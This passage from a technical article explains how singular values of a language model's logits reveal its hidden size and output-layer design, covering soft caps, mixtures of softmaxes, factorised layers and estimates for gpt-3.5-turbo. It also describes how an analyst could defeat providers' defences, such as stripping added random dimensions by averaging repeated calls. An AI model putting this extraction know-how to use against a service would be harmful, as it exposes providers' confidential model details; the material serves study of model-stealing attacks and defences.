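terms. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, cite this number as an upper limit on the rank of a cubed matrix, alongside the matrix's own dimensions. Damm and Dietrich (2022), in *Hadamard Powers and Kernel Perceptrons*, prove that the cube of almost any matrix of rank h reaches the limit. The exceptions are special cases that a tiny change to the matrix would remove.

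For the smallest Gemma 2 model, with a hidden size of 2,304, the formula gives about two billion, while the vocabulary has only 256,128 tokens. A hidden size of 115 would be enough to exceed that vocabulary. The cube alone can therefore fill every dimension of the data matrix.

Both results concern single powers, whereas a cap combines infinitely many. The toy model suggests why combining powers does not keep the rank low. Its cubed logits are all multiples of (27, 8, 1), its fifth powers are multiples of (243, 32, 1), and so on. Each power adds a new direction until none is left. By the same reasoning, capped logits should have the highest possible rank for all but exceptional choices of W and H. A trained model's matrices are not random, but there is no evident reason to expect them to be among the exceptions.

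### When the drop survives

The drop in singular values can remain even when the exact rank is full, because the new dimensions may be weak. Part of the cap's effect is to shrink all logits by about the same factor, which leaves the rank unchanged. Only the nonlinear part of its effect adds dimensions.

If the raw logits are normally distributed around zero with a small standard deviation τ, then with a cap of c = 30 the capped logits typically deviate from the best straight-line fit by about τ³/1,100. Doubling the raw logits therefore doubles the model's singular values but makes this distortion eight times as large.

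The next table applies this to the worked example, with 8,192 prompts, 100,000 tokens, a hidden size of 4,096 and evenly used directions. It uses the full tanh function instead of the series and treats the distortion as independent noise, which is a reasonable approximation here because the cubic terms spread over billions of possible directions.

| Spread of raw logits (τ) | Typical distortion | Top of the floor it creates | Smallest model singular value |
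|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 3 | 208 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 42 | 508 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 259 | 950 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1,100 | 1,560 |

At a spread of 2, the cap creates a floor about twice as high as the one from bfloat16 rounding of the same logits, but the gap is still very large. At a spread of 10, the last model value is less than four times the floor. At 20, Weyl's inequality no longer guarantees a gap.

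Higher precision or averaging lowers the floor from rounding or nondeterminism, but not the cap's distortion, which is the same in every run and every number format. A floor that doesn't drop when a researcher switches an open model from bfloat16 to float32 would point to a nonlinear output layer.

The average level of the raw logits also matters. Adding 20 to every raw logit does not change an uncapped model's probabilities, but in a capped model it moves the logits into the bend of the capping curve, where the expansion has a squared term as well as a cubed one. With τ = 2, the typical distortion would rise from 0.007 to about 0.07 and the floor from 3 to about 30, while the smallest model value would fall to about 138. Limite's curve is centred on −5, so it produces a squared term even when the raw logits are centred on zero.

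Capping distorts the logits more, and less predictably, when the model's directions differ in strength. If the singular values fall off as 1/i, a few strong directions dominate the logits, and their cubes and products dominate the distortion. Thirty directions have 4,960 such combinations. By a rough estimate, the strongest new direction at τ = 5 has a singular value above 1,000, compared with about 27 for the model's weakest original direction. The analyst would mistake the strongest combinations for dimensions of the model, and weaker ones would fill the gap below the model's smallest singular value. The singular values would then decline gradually over hundreds of positions instead of dropping at one.

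### Evidence from Gemma 2

Whether a real capped model keeps its drop depends on the size of its raw logits, and there is one partial measurement of that size. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a technique for finding which part of a network's internal state carries a concept, using pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "great" and "terrible" after two film reviews. The cap made Gemma-2-9B behave differently from the thirteen uncapped models in the study, so they ran it both with and without the cap.

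The raw logits of the two candidate words, measured at a hidden state halfway between those for the two sentences, had a typical size of about 42, or 1.4 times the cap. The cap reduces 42 to 26.6, and near that point a change of 1 in the raw logit changes the output by only about 0.22.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured which direction in the hidden state most affects the difference between the two words' logits. In a linear output layer, this direction is the same for every prompt, apart from small changes due to the final normalization. Their score for how closely the directions agree, which is 1 when they all match, was 0.9805 for Gemma with the cap and 0.9999 without it. Other large models scored almost the same as Gemma without the cap. If every direction were at the same angle to the average direction, that angle would be about 11 degrees with the cap and about 1 degree without it.

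The result confirms that the cap has a noticeable nonlinear effect on a trained model's output on ordinary text. It does not show how the singular values behave, because it covers only two plausible words per prompt, and the matrix for a rank test also contains the other 256,000 or so tokens. The drop in singular values could remain if most of those tokens have small raw logits, but probably would not if the cap affects the whole vocabulary as strongly as it affects these words.

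The weights of Gemma 2 are public, so a direct test would be simple. A researcher could collect the logits for the same prompts before and after the cap and compare the two sets of singular values.

### Reversing the cap

The tanh function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so anyone who knows the exact capped logits and c can recover the raw ones:

z = c · artanh(y/c)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The recovered logits are again the product of W and the hidden states, and their rank is at most h. For Limite, the corresponding formula is z = 7.5 · ln(y/(23 − y)) − 5.

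If a service returns log-probabilities, the analyst sees only yᵢ − k, where k is a constant shared by all tokens for a given prompt (c now denotes the cap). Centring is enough to remove the effect of k when the output layer is linear, but when the layer caps its logits, the analyst has to add k back before applying artanh, because artanh stretches large values more than small ones.

In the toy model with c = 3, a hidden state of 1 gives capped logits of (2.28, 1.75, 0.96), and inverting them gives (3, 2, 1). If the analyst's k is too large by 0.5, the inversion gives (4.94, 2.92, 1.60) instead. The inversion turns the constant error into one that differs from token to token, so centring does not remove it. The centred vector is (1.79, −0.24, −1.55), which is not a multiple of the correct (1, 0, −1).

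A logit bias does not reveal k if the service adds the bias after the cap, because the returned log-probabilities still depend only on differences between capped logits.

### Estimating the missing constant

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) deals with the same hidden constant in image classifiers. It estimates each image's logits by subtracting the mean log-probability from each log-probability, which assumes that the true logits average about zero. In the pre-trained classifiers it examined, the true mean was negligible compared with the logits. The same estimate could be a starting point for a capped language model, but the softmax does not force the average capped logit across a large vocabulary to be near zero.

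The cap limits the possible values of k. Every capped logit must lie between −c and c, so k can only take values that keep the logits of both the most likely and the least likely token inside that range. If a prompt's log-probabilities span 45 units and c is 30, the possible values of k cover an interval of only 15 units (60 − 45). c must be at least half the largest span over all prompts.

An analyst could also search for the constants that give the lowest rank. For each trial value of c and set of constants, they would invert the cap, centre the result and compute the singular values. These should drop sharply at h for the correct choice and less sharply for wrong ones.

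In the worked example, the search has 8,193 unknowns, one constant for each prompt plus c. A matrix of the example's size must satisfy about 393 million independent conditions to have rank 4,096, which is far more conditions than unknowns. This makes it plausible that the correct constants can be identified, but it does not prove that they are the only solution or that an algorithm would find them. The search is easier if c is known, as it is for Gemma.

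The largest-ratio rule would work poorly for such a search. If k is so large that the most likely token almost reaches the cap, the inverted logit becomes enormous. That single entry can produce a huge first singular value, and so a large ratio between the first and second that has nothing to do with the model's width. It is better to check whether the singular values after a candidate cut-off match the expected noise. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with new prompts, since the position of a genuine drop should not change.

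### Errors grow near the cap

Even with the right constants, the inversion magnifies errors in the data. A small error in y becomes an error in z that is larger by a factor of

1/(1 − (y/c)²)

For c = 30, this factor is 1.03 at y = 5, 1.8 at y = 20, 5.3 at y = 27 (nine-tenths of the cap), and 50 at y = 29.7. The typical bfloat16 rounding error for numbers between 16 and 32 is 0.036, which the factor increases to about 0.19 at y = 27.

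Closer to the cap, rounding loses almost all the information about the raw logits. The two largest bfloat16 values below 30 are 29.75 and 29.875, which correspond to raw logits of about 82 and 93. Raw logits above about 103 round to exactly 30, where the inverse of the cap is infinite. Storing the capped logits in float32 avoids this problem over the same range, because float32 values near 30 are only 0.000002 apart.

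An error in k grows by the same factors. If k is 0.1 too large, a token at y = 5 shifts by 0.103 and a token at y = 27 by about 0.5. Centring removes only the part of this shift that all tokens share.

The simplest remedy is to leave out tokens whose capped logits come near the limit in any of the prompts. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens still leaves plenty to choose from, unless most of them lie near the cap. Choosing tokens with logits near zero also helps an analyst who cannot invert the cap, because the cap is nearly linear there. But a smaller selection tolerates less noise, so discarding a token helps only if its magnified error outweighs the benefit of keeping its data.

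## What does rank measure in other output layers?

A soft cap applies a nonlinear function to each logit separately after the output matrix produces it. Other output layers average several predictions, or pass the hidden state through an extra layer before computing the logits. Depending on the design, the singular values may show no clear drop, or they may drop sharply at an index other than the network's width.

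### Averaging several softmaxes

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, introduced the mixture of softmaxes to free language models from the rank limit. For each prompt, the model computes K hidden vectors g₁, …, g_K instead of one. It turns each into a probability distribution with the same output matrix and averages the results:

pᵢ = Σₖ πₖ · softmax(Wgₖ)ᵢ

The weights πₖ add up to 1 and, like the hidden vectors, change from prompt to prompt.

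In the toy model with output matrix (3, 2, 1), let K be 2 and the hidden states be 1 and −1, with equal weights. The two softmaxes give (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), and their average is (0.38, 0.24, 0.38). The centred log-probabilities of this average are about (0.14, −0.29, 0.14). No single hidden state could produce them, because the centred log-probabilities from a single hidden state are always a multiple of (1, 0, −1).

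To see why the average leaves the subspace, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the log-probabilities that two softmaxes give to token i, with weights π and 1 − π. The model's log-probability is

log pᵢ = log(π exp(aᵢ) + (1 − π) exp(bᵢ))

When aᵢ and bᵢ are close together, this is approximately

πaᵢ + (1 − π)bᵢ + ½π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, the first two terms are the logits of the averaged hidden vector πg₁ + (1 − π)g₂, so they stay within h dimensions. The third term squares a difference of logits, and squaring creates products of hidden-state entries, much as cubing does under a soft cap. There are h(h + 1)/2 such products, so a width of 280 gives 39,340 possible new directions, more than enough to span the logit space of a 10,000-token vocabulary.

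The rank limit returns if the model averages the hidden vectors before applying a single softmax. Yang and colleagues call this design a mixture of contexts. They point out that mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks, also mix before the softmax. So a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary output layer still has logits of rank at most h.

They measured the ranks of all three designs on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, with a vocabulary of 10,000:

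| Output layer | Width of each hidden vector | Number of softmaxes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Mixture of contexts | 280 | 1 | 280 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 280 | 3 | 6,467 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 280 | 5 | 8,930 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 280 | 10 | 9,973 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 280 | 15 | 9,981 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 280 | 20 | 9,981 |

Three hidden vectors of width 280 contain only 840 numbers, but the rank is 6,467, so the rank is not a multiple of the width. In exact arithmetic, three softmaxes would probably give the matrix full rank. The lower ranks measured with three and five softmaxes more likely mean that some new directions were too weak to detect.

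Yang and colleagues counted every singular value above the expected roundoff error, so their figures are close to exact ranks. In their plot, which puts all three designs on the same scale, most singular values from the mixture of softmaxes are several orders of magnitude larger than those from the other two designs. This rules out a drop to rounding error at position 280, but there could still be a smaller drop there among the 9,981 values.

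### When one softmax dominates

A drop near h can survive if one softmax supplies almost all of the probability of every token. The exact formula for two softmaxes can be rewritten as

log pᵢ = aᵢ + log π + log(1 + ((1 − π)/π) exp(bᵢ − aᵢ))

If the last term is negligible for all tokens, only aᵢ and a shared constant remain. Centring removes the constant and returns the vector to the output subspace. This holds even if a different softmax dominates for each prompt, because all the softmaxes use the same output matrix.

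A large weight does not guarantee this. Suppose the first softmax has a weight of 99 per cent, but the second gives a rare token 99 times the probability that the first does. The two then contribute equally to that token's score. Rare tokens make up most of the data in a rank test, and their probabilities can easily differ that much between two softmaxes.

The next table gives a rough estimate for the worked example, which has 8,192 prompts, 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. The estimate assumes that the two hidden vectors are unrelated, that each softmax's logits have a standard deviation of 2, and that the nonlinear part of the result acts like independent noise.

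| Weight of second softmax | Typical distortion | Top of the floor it creates | Smallest model singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 280 | 150 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 130 | 190 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 50 | 205 |

The drop disappears when the two softmaxes have equal weights. When the second softmax has 1 per cent of the total weight, the smallest model value is about one and a half times the largest value in the floor, but Weyl's inequality does not guarantee a gap. The second softmax's weight must fall to about a thousandth of the total before the inequality guarantees the drop, assuming the model uses its directions evenly.

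The drop can also survive if the softmaxes are nearly the same. When their logits differ by a standard deviation of only 0.5, equal weights create a floor of about 18. Yang and colleagues compute all the hidden vectors from the same network state, so the vectors may be more alike than assumed in the table, but nobody appears to have measured this in a large model.

### Do large models use such layers?

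There appears to be no public description of a large deployed model that uses a mixture of softmaxes, though companies rarely disclose the output layers of closed models. One likely reason is that the method is slow. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many proposed changes to a 223-million-parameter Transformer. The mixture of softmaxes improved the model's results but made it almost 40 per cent slower. Yang and colleagues had found that training with up to 15 softmaxes mostly took two to three times as long.

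The benefit of a higher rank is also limited. Yang and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 58.6 with three softmaxes to 56.0 with fifteen, then rose slightly with twenty. They took this as evidence that natural language needs a high rank. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with a hidden size of just 2 can give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. Wide models can therefore predict well without a high-rank output layer.

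The nearest recent design is cheaper. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters that average an ordinary softmax with a copy distribution:

pᵢ = (1 − λ) · softmax(Wg)ᵢ + λ · copyᵢ

The copy distribution gives probability only to tokens that have already appeared in the text. The model sets the weight λ separately for each prediction. Adding the copy distribution increases computation by about 3 per cent in the largest model tested.

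This mixture raises the rank too, but an analyst can get around it. For a token that does not appear in the prompt, the copy term is zero, so

log pᵢ = log softmax(Wg)ᵢ + log(1 − λ)

The extra term is the same for all such tokens. If the analyst keeps only tokens that appear in none of the prompts and centres the scores over those tokens, the rank is again at most h. Short prompts leave nearly the whole vocabulary available. On a commercial service, the provider's hidden instructions would also count as part of the text, so the analyst would have to find and discard the tokens they contain. This is a derivation, but researchers could test it on the models Godey and Artzi have released.

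### A clear drop at a different number

A factorised output layer replaces the output matrix with two smaller ones:

z = UPg

P shortens the hidden state from h entries to t, and U turns those t numbers into V logits. U has only t columns, so the rank is at most t. If t were larger than h, the rank would be at most h, because the outputs of P can't span more dimensions than its inputs. The measured rank therefore shows the smaller of h and t.

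OPT-350M, an open model that Meta released in 2022, has such a layer. Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json* lists a hidden size of 1,024, a vocabulary of 50,272 and a "word_embed_proj_dim" of 512. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this last setting shortens the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. vLLM's code gives the embeddings this width and adds separate projections into and out of the network. The title of a correction to Hugging Face's software, SemanticDiff's *OPTForCausalLM lm_head input size should be config.word_embed_proj_dim*, indicates that the output layer's input has the same width.

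The logits of OPT-350M should therefore have rank 512, with no drop in the singular values at position 1,024. The factorisation cuts the output weights from about 51 million to 26 million. An outsider who saw only the singular values could not tell this model from one that is 512 wide throughout.

No rank test of OPT-350M seems to have been published, but the Penn Treebank results include a similar case. In the mixture of contexts model, the last recurrent layer was 620 wide, another layer reduced its output to 280 before the softmax, and the measured rank was 280.

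With the adaptive softmax, which Fedus and colleagues also tested, the measured rank can depend on which tokens an analyst tracks. This output layer divides the vocabulary into groups by frequency, and in the original version the model shortens the hidden vector before scoring the rarer groups. If it shortens the vector from 4,096 entries to 1,024 for one group, an analyst who tracks only tokens from that group would find 1,024 dimensions. Including common tokens could reveal all 4,096.

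Each rare group also has its own softmax, with its own normalizing constant. Centring over the whole vocabulary removes only one shared constant, so each rare group can add a false dimension. With two such groups, the dimension count could reach h + 2. Centring each group separately would remove the extra dimensions, if the analyst knows which tokens are in each group.

Some models add a fixed bias to each token's logit, which can raise the count by one. Subtracting the average logits over all prompts, as in the test for LayerNorm, removes the bias. Carlini and colleagues did this with Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model with output biases, and the singular value at position h remained large, as expected for a model with RMSNorm.

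### Vocabularies smaller than the hidden size

The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows, and the data matrix has one row per vocabulary token. If the vocabulary is smaller than the hidden size h, the vocabulary size limits the rank and no drop can appear at h. Finlayson and colleagues mention ByT5, MegaByte and MambaByte, which work with bytes instead of larger tokens. A byte has 256 possible values, so even with a few special tokens the vocabulary is far smaller than the hidden size of a typical large model.

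Centring can create a misleading gap in the singular values here, because the centred scores for each prompt add up to zero, which removes one dimension. With 256 tokens, the first 255 singular values would be substantial and the last would be rounding error. The largest-ratio rule would then return 255, which is only a lower bound on h. Collecting scores for several successive bytes doesn't solve the problem, because the model computes a new hidden state for each byte.

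*On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) describes a Transformer with a hidden size of 512 that predicts individual speech sounds. It has only 39 outputs besides boundary and padding tokens, so the measured rank of its logits could not exceed about 40. Another version uses the same network to predict words from a vocabulary of roughly 56,000, and its logits should have the full rank of 512.

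A small vocabulary also removes the reason for mixing softmaxes. Yang and colleagues trained character-level models on text made up of letters and spaces. The single-softmax model had a width of 1,024, far more than the number of characters, and the best mixtures only matched its test error of 1.49 bits per character.

A provider could hide a model's width by switching to a model that outputs bytes instead of tokens. Finlayson and colleagues consider changing the architecture the most expensive of the defences they discuss, because the provider has to train a new model. They say it would also avoid other problems caused by large vocabularies.

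### Two designs meant to hide the width

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the output layer as defences. The first splits the layer in two and places a nonlinear function φ between the parts:

z = Uφ(Pg)

P now expands the hidden state to t entries. The nonlinear function can spread the results over all t dimensions, and because t is larger than the vocabulary size V, U does not limit the rank of the logits either.

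This design requires a very large matrix. U has V × t entries, so its size grows with the square of the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens, it would have over 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million in the ordinary output matrix of a model with a hidden size of 4,096. The model would have to use all of them for every token it generates. Carlini and colleagues call the design "not very efficient" and do not report testing it.

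A version with fewer weights would still limit the rank, but the limit would mislead an analyst about the hidden size. With a hidden size of 4,096 and t = 8,192, the logits could have rank 8,192, and the singular values would drop there. The two matrices would have about 850 million weights, roughly twice the original number. In either version, if the nonlinear function is nearly linear over the range the model uses, the singular values could still drop visibly at h, as they can with a weak soft cap.

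The second defence works on a model that is already trained. The provider adds extra columns to the output matrix, perpendicular to the existing ones, and extends each hidden state with random numbers. If V_extra holds the new columns and r the random numbers, the logits become

z = Wg + V_extra · r

The singular values of the original GPT-2 Small dropped near its true hidden size of 768. After Carlini and colleagues added 256 dimensions, the drop moved to 1,024.

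The change requires no retraining, but it enlarges the output layer by a third (about 13 million weights) and adds random errors to the predictions. The researchers aimed to make the new directions strong enough to look realistic but too weak to materially affect the predictions. They do not report how much the predictions changed.

The worked example gives a rough idea of this second drawback. To make a model with a hidden size of 4,096 appear to have one of 5,120, the provider has to add 1,024 directions. If the model uses its real directions evenly, the weakest has a singular value of about 209, and matching it takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.23 in each logit. Noise of that size changes a token's odds by about a quarter. If the singular values instead fall off as 1/i and the weakest is about 11, a standard deviation of 0.012 is enough, which changes the odds by little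 more than 1 per cent. The disguise therefore changes the odds least in models that have weak directions.

If the server draws new random numbers for every call, an analyst with single-pass vectors can send one prompt many times and subtract the average output, leaving only the random part. The rank of that part equals the number of added dimensions. For the widened GPT-2 Small, this would be 256, and subtracting it from 1,024 gives the true hidden size of 768.

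If the random numbers were fresh for each call, the disguise would also fail against anyone who assembles vectors from separate calls. Each group of tokens would have its own random error, and the errors would spread over all directions instead of filling the 1,024 new ones. With noise of 0.23, the floor would be about 95, well below 209, so the drop would return to position 4,096. The provider can avoid both problems by computing the random numbers from the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same numbers.

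### How to read the count for each layer

The table compares these designs, where h is the network's width and V is the vocabulary size. Its entries apply when the scores are centred, there are enough prompts and there is little other noise.

| Output layer | Expected singular values | What the count means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | Sharp drop at h | The hidden size | Measured on open and commercial models |
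| Soft cap | Drop at h if most logits are small compared with the cap | The hidden size, if the drop is clear | Derived |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Usually no sharp drop, but one near h if a single softmax dominates | Without a drop, mainly the size of the data and the noise level | Near-full rank measured; surviving drop derived |
| Softmax plus copying | Drop at h for tokens that appear in no prompt | The hidden size | Derived |
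| Factorised layer with inner width t < h | Sharp drop at t | The inner width; the network may be wider | Measured on a small recurrent model; derived for OPT-350M |
| Adaptive softmax | Drop at or slightly above h, or lower for rare tokens alone | Depends on the selected tokens | Derived |
| Vocabulary smaller than h | Substantial values up to V − 1 | The vocabulary size; the network is at least about that wide | Derived |
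| Split layer with t > V | No drop at h if the nonlinear function is strong | The size of the data | Derived |
| Split layer with h < t < V | Drop at t if the nonlinear function is strong | The inner width; the network is narrower | Derived |
| Output layer with m random dimensions added | Drop at h + m | The disguised width; the network is narrower | Measured on GPT-2 Small |

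## What does a measured width say about the rest of the model?

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The hidden size is only one of the choices that determine that number. A developer can double the number of layers without changing the shape of the output matrix or the rank of the logits. Estimating the total size from a measured width therefore depends on assumptions about how developers usually build models.

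### From width to parameter count

The usual estimate applies to a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. In each layer, the attention part has four h × h matrices, or 4h² parameters. The feed-forward part traditionally expands the hidden state to 4h entries and shrinks it again, which takes two matrices of 4h² parameters each. That makes 12h² per layer, and the whole network has about

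12 × layers × h²

parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and hidden states into logits.

For h = 4,096, each layer has about 201 million parameters, so a 32-layer model has 6.4 billion and a 64-layer model has 12.9 billion. A rank measurement would return 4,096 for both.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's parameter count from their guess that its hidden size was 4,096. Most known transformers of that width had around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token. A very different number would make the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, and they note that such models often perform worse. They also warn that its total parameter count could be much higher if it is a mixture of experts.

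Open models released since then show how much this caveat matters. The published configurations of three models from 2025 all give a hidden size of 4,096:

| Model | Layers | 12 × layers × h² | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7.2 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46 | 9.3 billion | 12 billion | 106 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 | 18.9 billion | 22 billion | 235 billion |

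The largest model has about 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. Even their active parameter counts differ by a factor of almost three, mainly because the largest model has many more layers. If the number of layers is known, the formula gives a fairly close estimate of the active parameter count, but the rank provides no information about the number of layers.

Dense models can also deviate from the pattern. Google's Gemma 2 27B has a hidden size of 4,608, which is within the range where the singular values of gpt-3.5-turbo dropped. The formula gives 11.7 billion parameters for its 46 layers, less than half the true number, mainly because its feed-forward layers expand the hidden state eightfold instead of fourfold and use three matrices instead of two. If gpt-3.5-turbo is 4,608 wide, the closest published model could just as well be a dense one with 27 billion parameters as one with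 7 billion.

### What an error of 500 does

The guess of 4,096 is about 500 below the measured drop. The estimated size grows with the square of the width h, so raising h from 4,096 to 4,596 multiplies the estimate by 1.26. For a 32-layer model, it rises from 6.4 to 8.1 billion parameters. Developers often make wider models deeper too, and if the number of layers grew in proportion to the width, the estimate would rise by 41 per cent, to 9.1 billion.

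For a model of this width, such an error is small compared with the uncertainty about layers and experts. It matters more for narrow models. Adding 500 to a width of 1,024 more than doubles the estimated parameter count, while adding 500 to a width of 8,192 raises it by 13 per cent.

The same three researchers are more cautious about the width in a later paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). They list gpt-3.5-turbo at 4,650 and label this figure an upper limit.

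### Other evidence on total size

Some newer methods estimate the total number of parameters from a model's text alone. They offer a rough check on the 7 billion figure.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, such as the year a museum was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its parameters. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models and found that each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The size estimates are coarse, with a 90 per cent prediction interval that extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

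In this test, gpt-3.5-turbo answered 62.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Li converts another model's score of 61.9 per cent into 236 billion parameters. The same conversion would give gpt-3.5-turbo about 245 billion, with an interval from roughly 75 to 800 billion. Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 34 and 46 per cent.

Therefore, gpt-3.5-turbo is unlikely to be a dense model with 7 billion parameters. If it were, the method would have overestimated its size 35-fold, whereas the worst overestimate Li reports for an open model is sevenfold. The comparison is imperfect because Li lists the model only as "gpt-3.5-turbo", without a version number. Also, 401 of the original 1,400 questions came from GPT-5, another OpenAI model, and this might favour models trained on similar data. However, most of those 401 were among the easiest questions, which nearly all models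 answer correctly.

The result does not rule out 7 billion active parameters. Li found that among mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, while active size explained 41 per cent. A model that stores facts in many experts but uses only a few at a time could fit both estimates. A dense model with far more than 7 billion parameters could also fit both if it was unusually deep or had very wide feed-forward layers.

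*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. The method gives a model fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and measures how often it predicts the next word correctly. Larger models memorize more of these texts, so a model's accuracy gives a lower bound on its size. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 dense open models, then tested it on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and the bounds were correct for all 16.

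Both methods work on services that return no log-probabilities, where a rank measurement may be impossible. But they don't measure width, and their errors are far larger than those of a clean rank measurement. With both a width and a total size, an analyst can at least check whether they fit a dense model of ordinary depth.

### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

The singular values can also reveal a detail of the layer just before the output matrix. Nearly all language models with public designs normalize the hidden state there, using one of two formulas:

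LayerNorm(x) = scale ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + bias

RMSNorm(x) = scale ⊙ x / rms(x)

Here sd is the standard deviation of the vector's entries, and rms is the square root of the average of their squares. The scale and bias are learned vectors that stay the same for every prompt, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes RMSNorm without a bias. Some versions add one, but this does not affect the test.

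Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm removes one dimension, but adding the bias usually restores it. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries and the scale is 1 for both. Before adding the bias, LayerNorm can only return (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which lie on one line. Adding a bias of (0.5, 0.2) turns these into (1.5, −0.8) and (−0.5, 1.2), which span two dimensions.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish LayerNorm from RMSNorm by subtracting the average output over all prompts, which cancels the bias. In the example, this leaves only multiples of (1, −1) with LayerNorm, so the rank falls from 2 to 1. RMSNorm can return any point on a circle, so its outputs still span two dimensions after the subtraction. In a full-sized model, the h-th singular value falls to the noise floor with LayerNorm and stays large with RMSNorm.

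The test correctly separated GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, from LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, although below 32-bit precision it needed the two adjustments described earlier.

Carlini and colleagues then applied the test to the log-probabilities they had collected from ada and babbage. The singular value at position h dropped for both, as expected given that GPT-3 models inherited almost all of their architecture from GPT-2. The researchers could not test the two gpt-3.5-turbo models because they had deleted their data for those models, for security reasons, before devising the test.

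The Gopher-7B result from the previous section shows that the test detects LayerNorm rather than biases, because that model has biases but uses RMSNorm. The open models could not separate the two explanations, since none of those with RMSNorm had biases.

### Why noise hides this signal first

An error of one dimension in a width of 4,096 changes the estimated number of parameters by only 0.05 per cent, but it can reverse the result of the normalization test. The hidden sizes that Carlini and colleagues measured for open models were uncertain by one or two dimensions, which is as large as the difference the test has to detect.

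The normalization test is also more vulnerable to noise than a width estimate, because it depends on whether one more direction exists among the weakest, where the model's singular values are closest to the noise floor. A width estimate uses thousands of directions, so it is still accurate to within a fraction of a per cent if noise hides the weakest ten.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes one direction, which is easy to detect if the model uses its directions evenly. In the worked example from earlier sections, the model's smallest singular value is then at least 209, and rounding the logits to bfloat16 produces a noise floor of about 15. LayerNorm would therefore lower the value at position 4,096 from above 200 to about 15. But if the singular values fall off as 1/i, the smallest is about 11, which is below the noise floor. Neighbouring values near the end of the list then differ by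 a few hundredths of a per cent, so removing one direction has no visible effect.

Comparing the count before and after the subtraction helps because some errors affect both counts equally. For example, a corrupted output that adds a false dimension usually adds it to both. The comparison still requires locating the gap to a single position in each count. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues could locate the gap only to within a range of 50 positions, so their published measurement could not have settled the question.

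Even a clear result has other possible explanations. If one direction of the hidden state has the same value for every prompt, subtracting the average removes it too, and a model with RMSNorm looks like one with LayerNorm. A model using LayerNorm without a bias would look like one with RMSNorm, because its rank would be h − 1 both before and after the subtraction. If h is 4,096, an analyst might notice that the measured 4,095 is an unusual width.

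### A toy network below the output layer

The last normalization is still very close to the output. Khilar used a toy network to study what the logits reveal about the layers before that normalization.

The network starts from 8 freely chosen numbers, which stand for the content of a prompt. A fixed matrix B turns them into a vector x with 64 entries. A feed-forward block with 32 inner units then computes

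x + W₂ · tanh(W₁x)

and the network normalizes the result and multiplies it by the output matrix. The width is 64, but the logits have rank 40.

The number 40 is the sum of two limits, though Khilar does not spell this out. The vector x is computed from 8 numbers, so it can vary in only 8 dimensions. The block adds a combination of the 32 columns of W₂, which contributes up to 32 more. The normalization in this example only rescales each vector, which adds no dimensions, so the total is at most 8 + 32 = 40. An analyst would see a clean drop at position 40 and no sign that the network is 64 wide.

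The content has even fewer dimensions than the rank. The 8 numbers trace out a curved surface that needs 40 dimensions to contain it, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs a plane. Khilar measured the dimension of the surface itself, called its intrinsic dimension, by counting the directions in which small groups of neighbouring points varied. This method would give 1 for a circle, because a short piece of a circle is almost straight. It gave 7 to 8 for the toy network.

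A control network without the extra block had a rank of 64 and an intrinsic dimension of 62, close to the 63 expected for the surface of a sphere in 64 dimensions. A large difference between the two measures can therefore reveal a nonlinear layer that the singular values alone would not show.

Other properties of the network cannot be determined from its logits. Khilar added two inner units that receive the same input and have opposite effects on the output, so they always cancel. This raised the inner width from 32 to 34 but left the outputs the same to within rounding error, so no analysis of the logits, however precise, could distinguish the two networks.

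The same is true of most of the matrix W₁. Since x varies in only 8 of its 64 dimensions, changing the entries of W₁ that act on the other 56 leaves every output the same. Those entries account for 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 parameters, or 87.5 per cent.

### What carries over to real models

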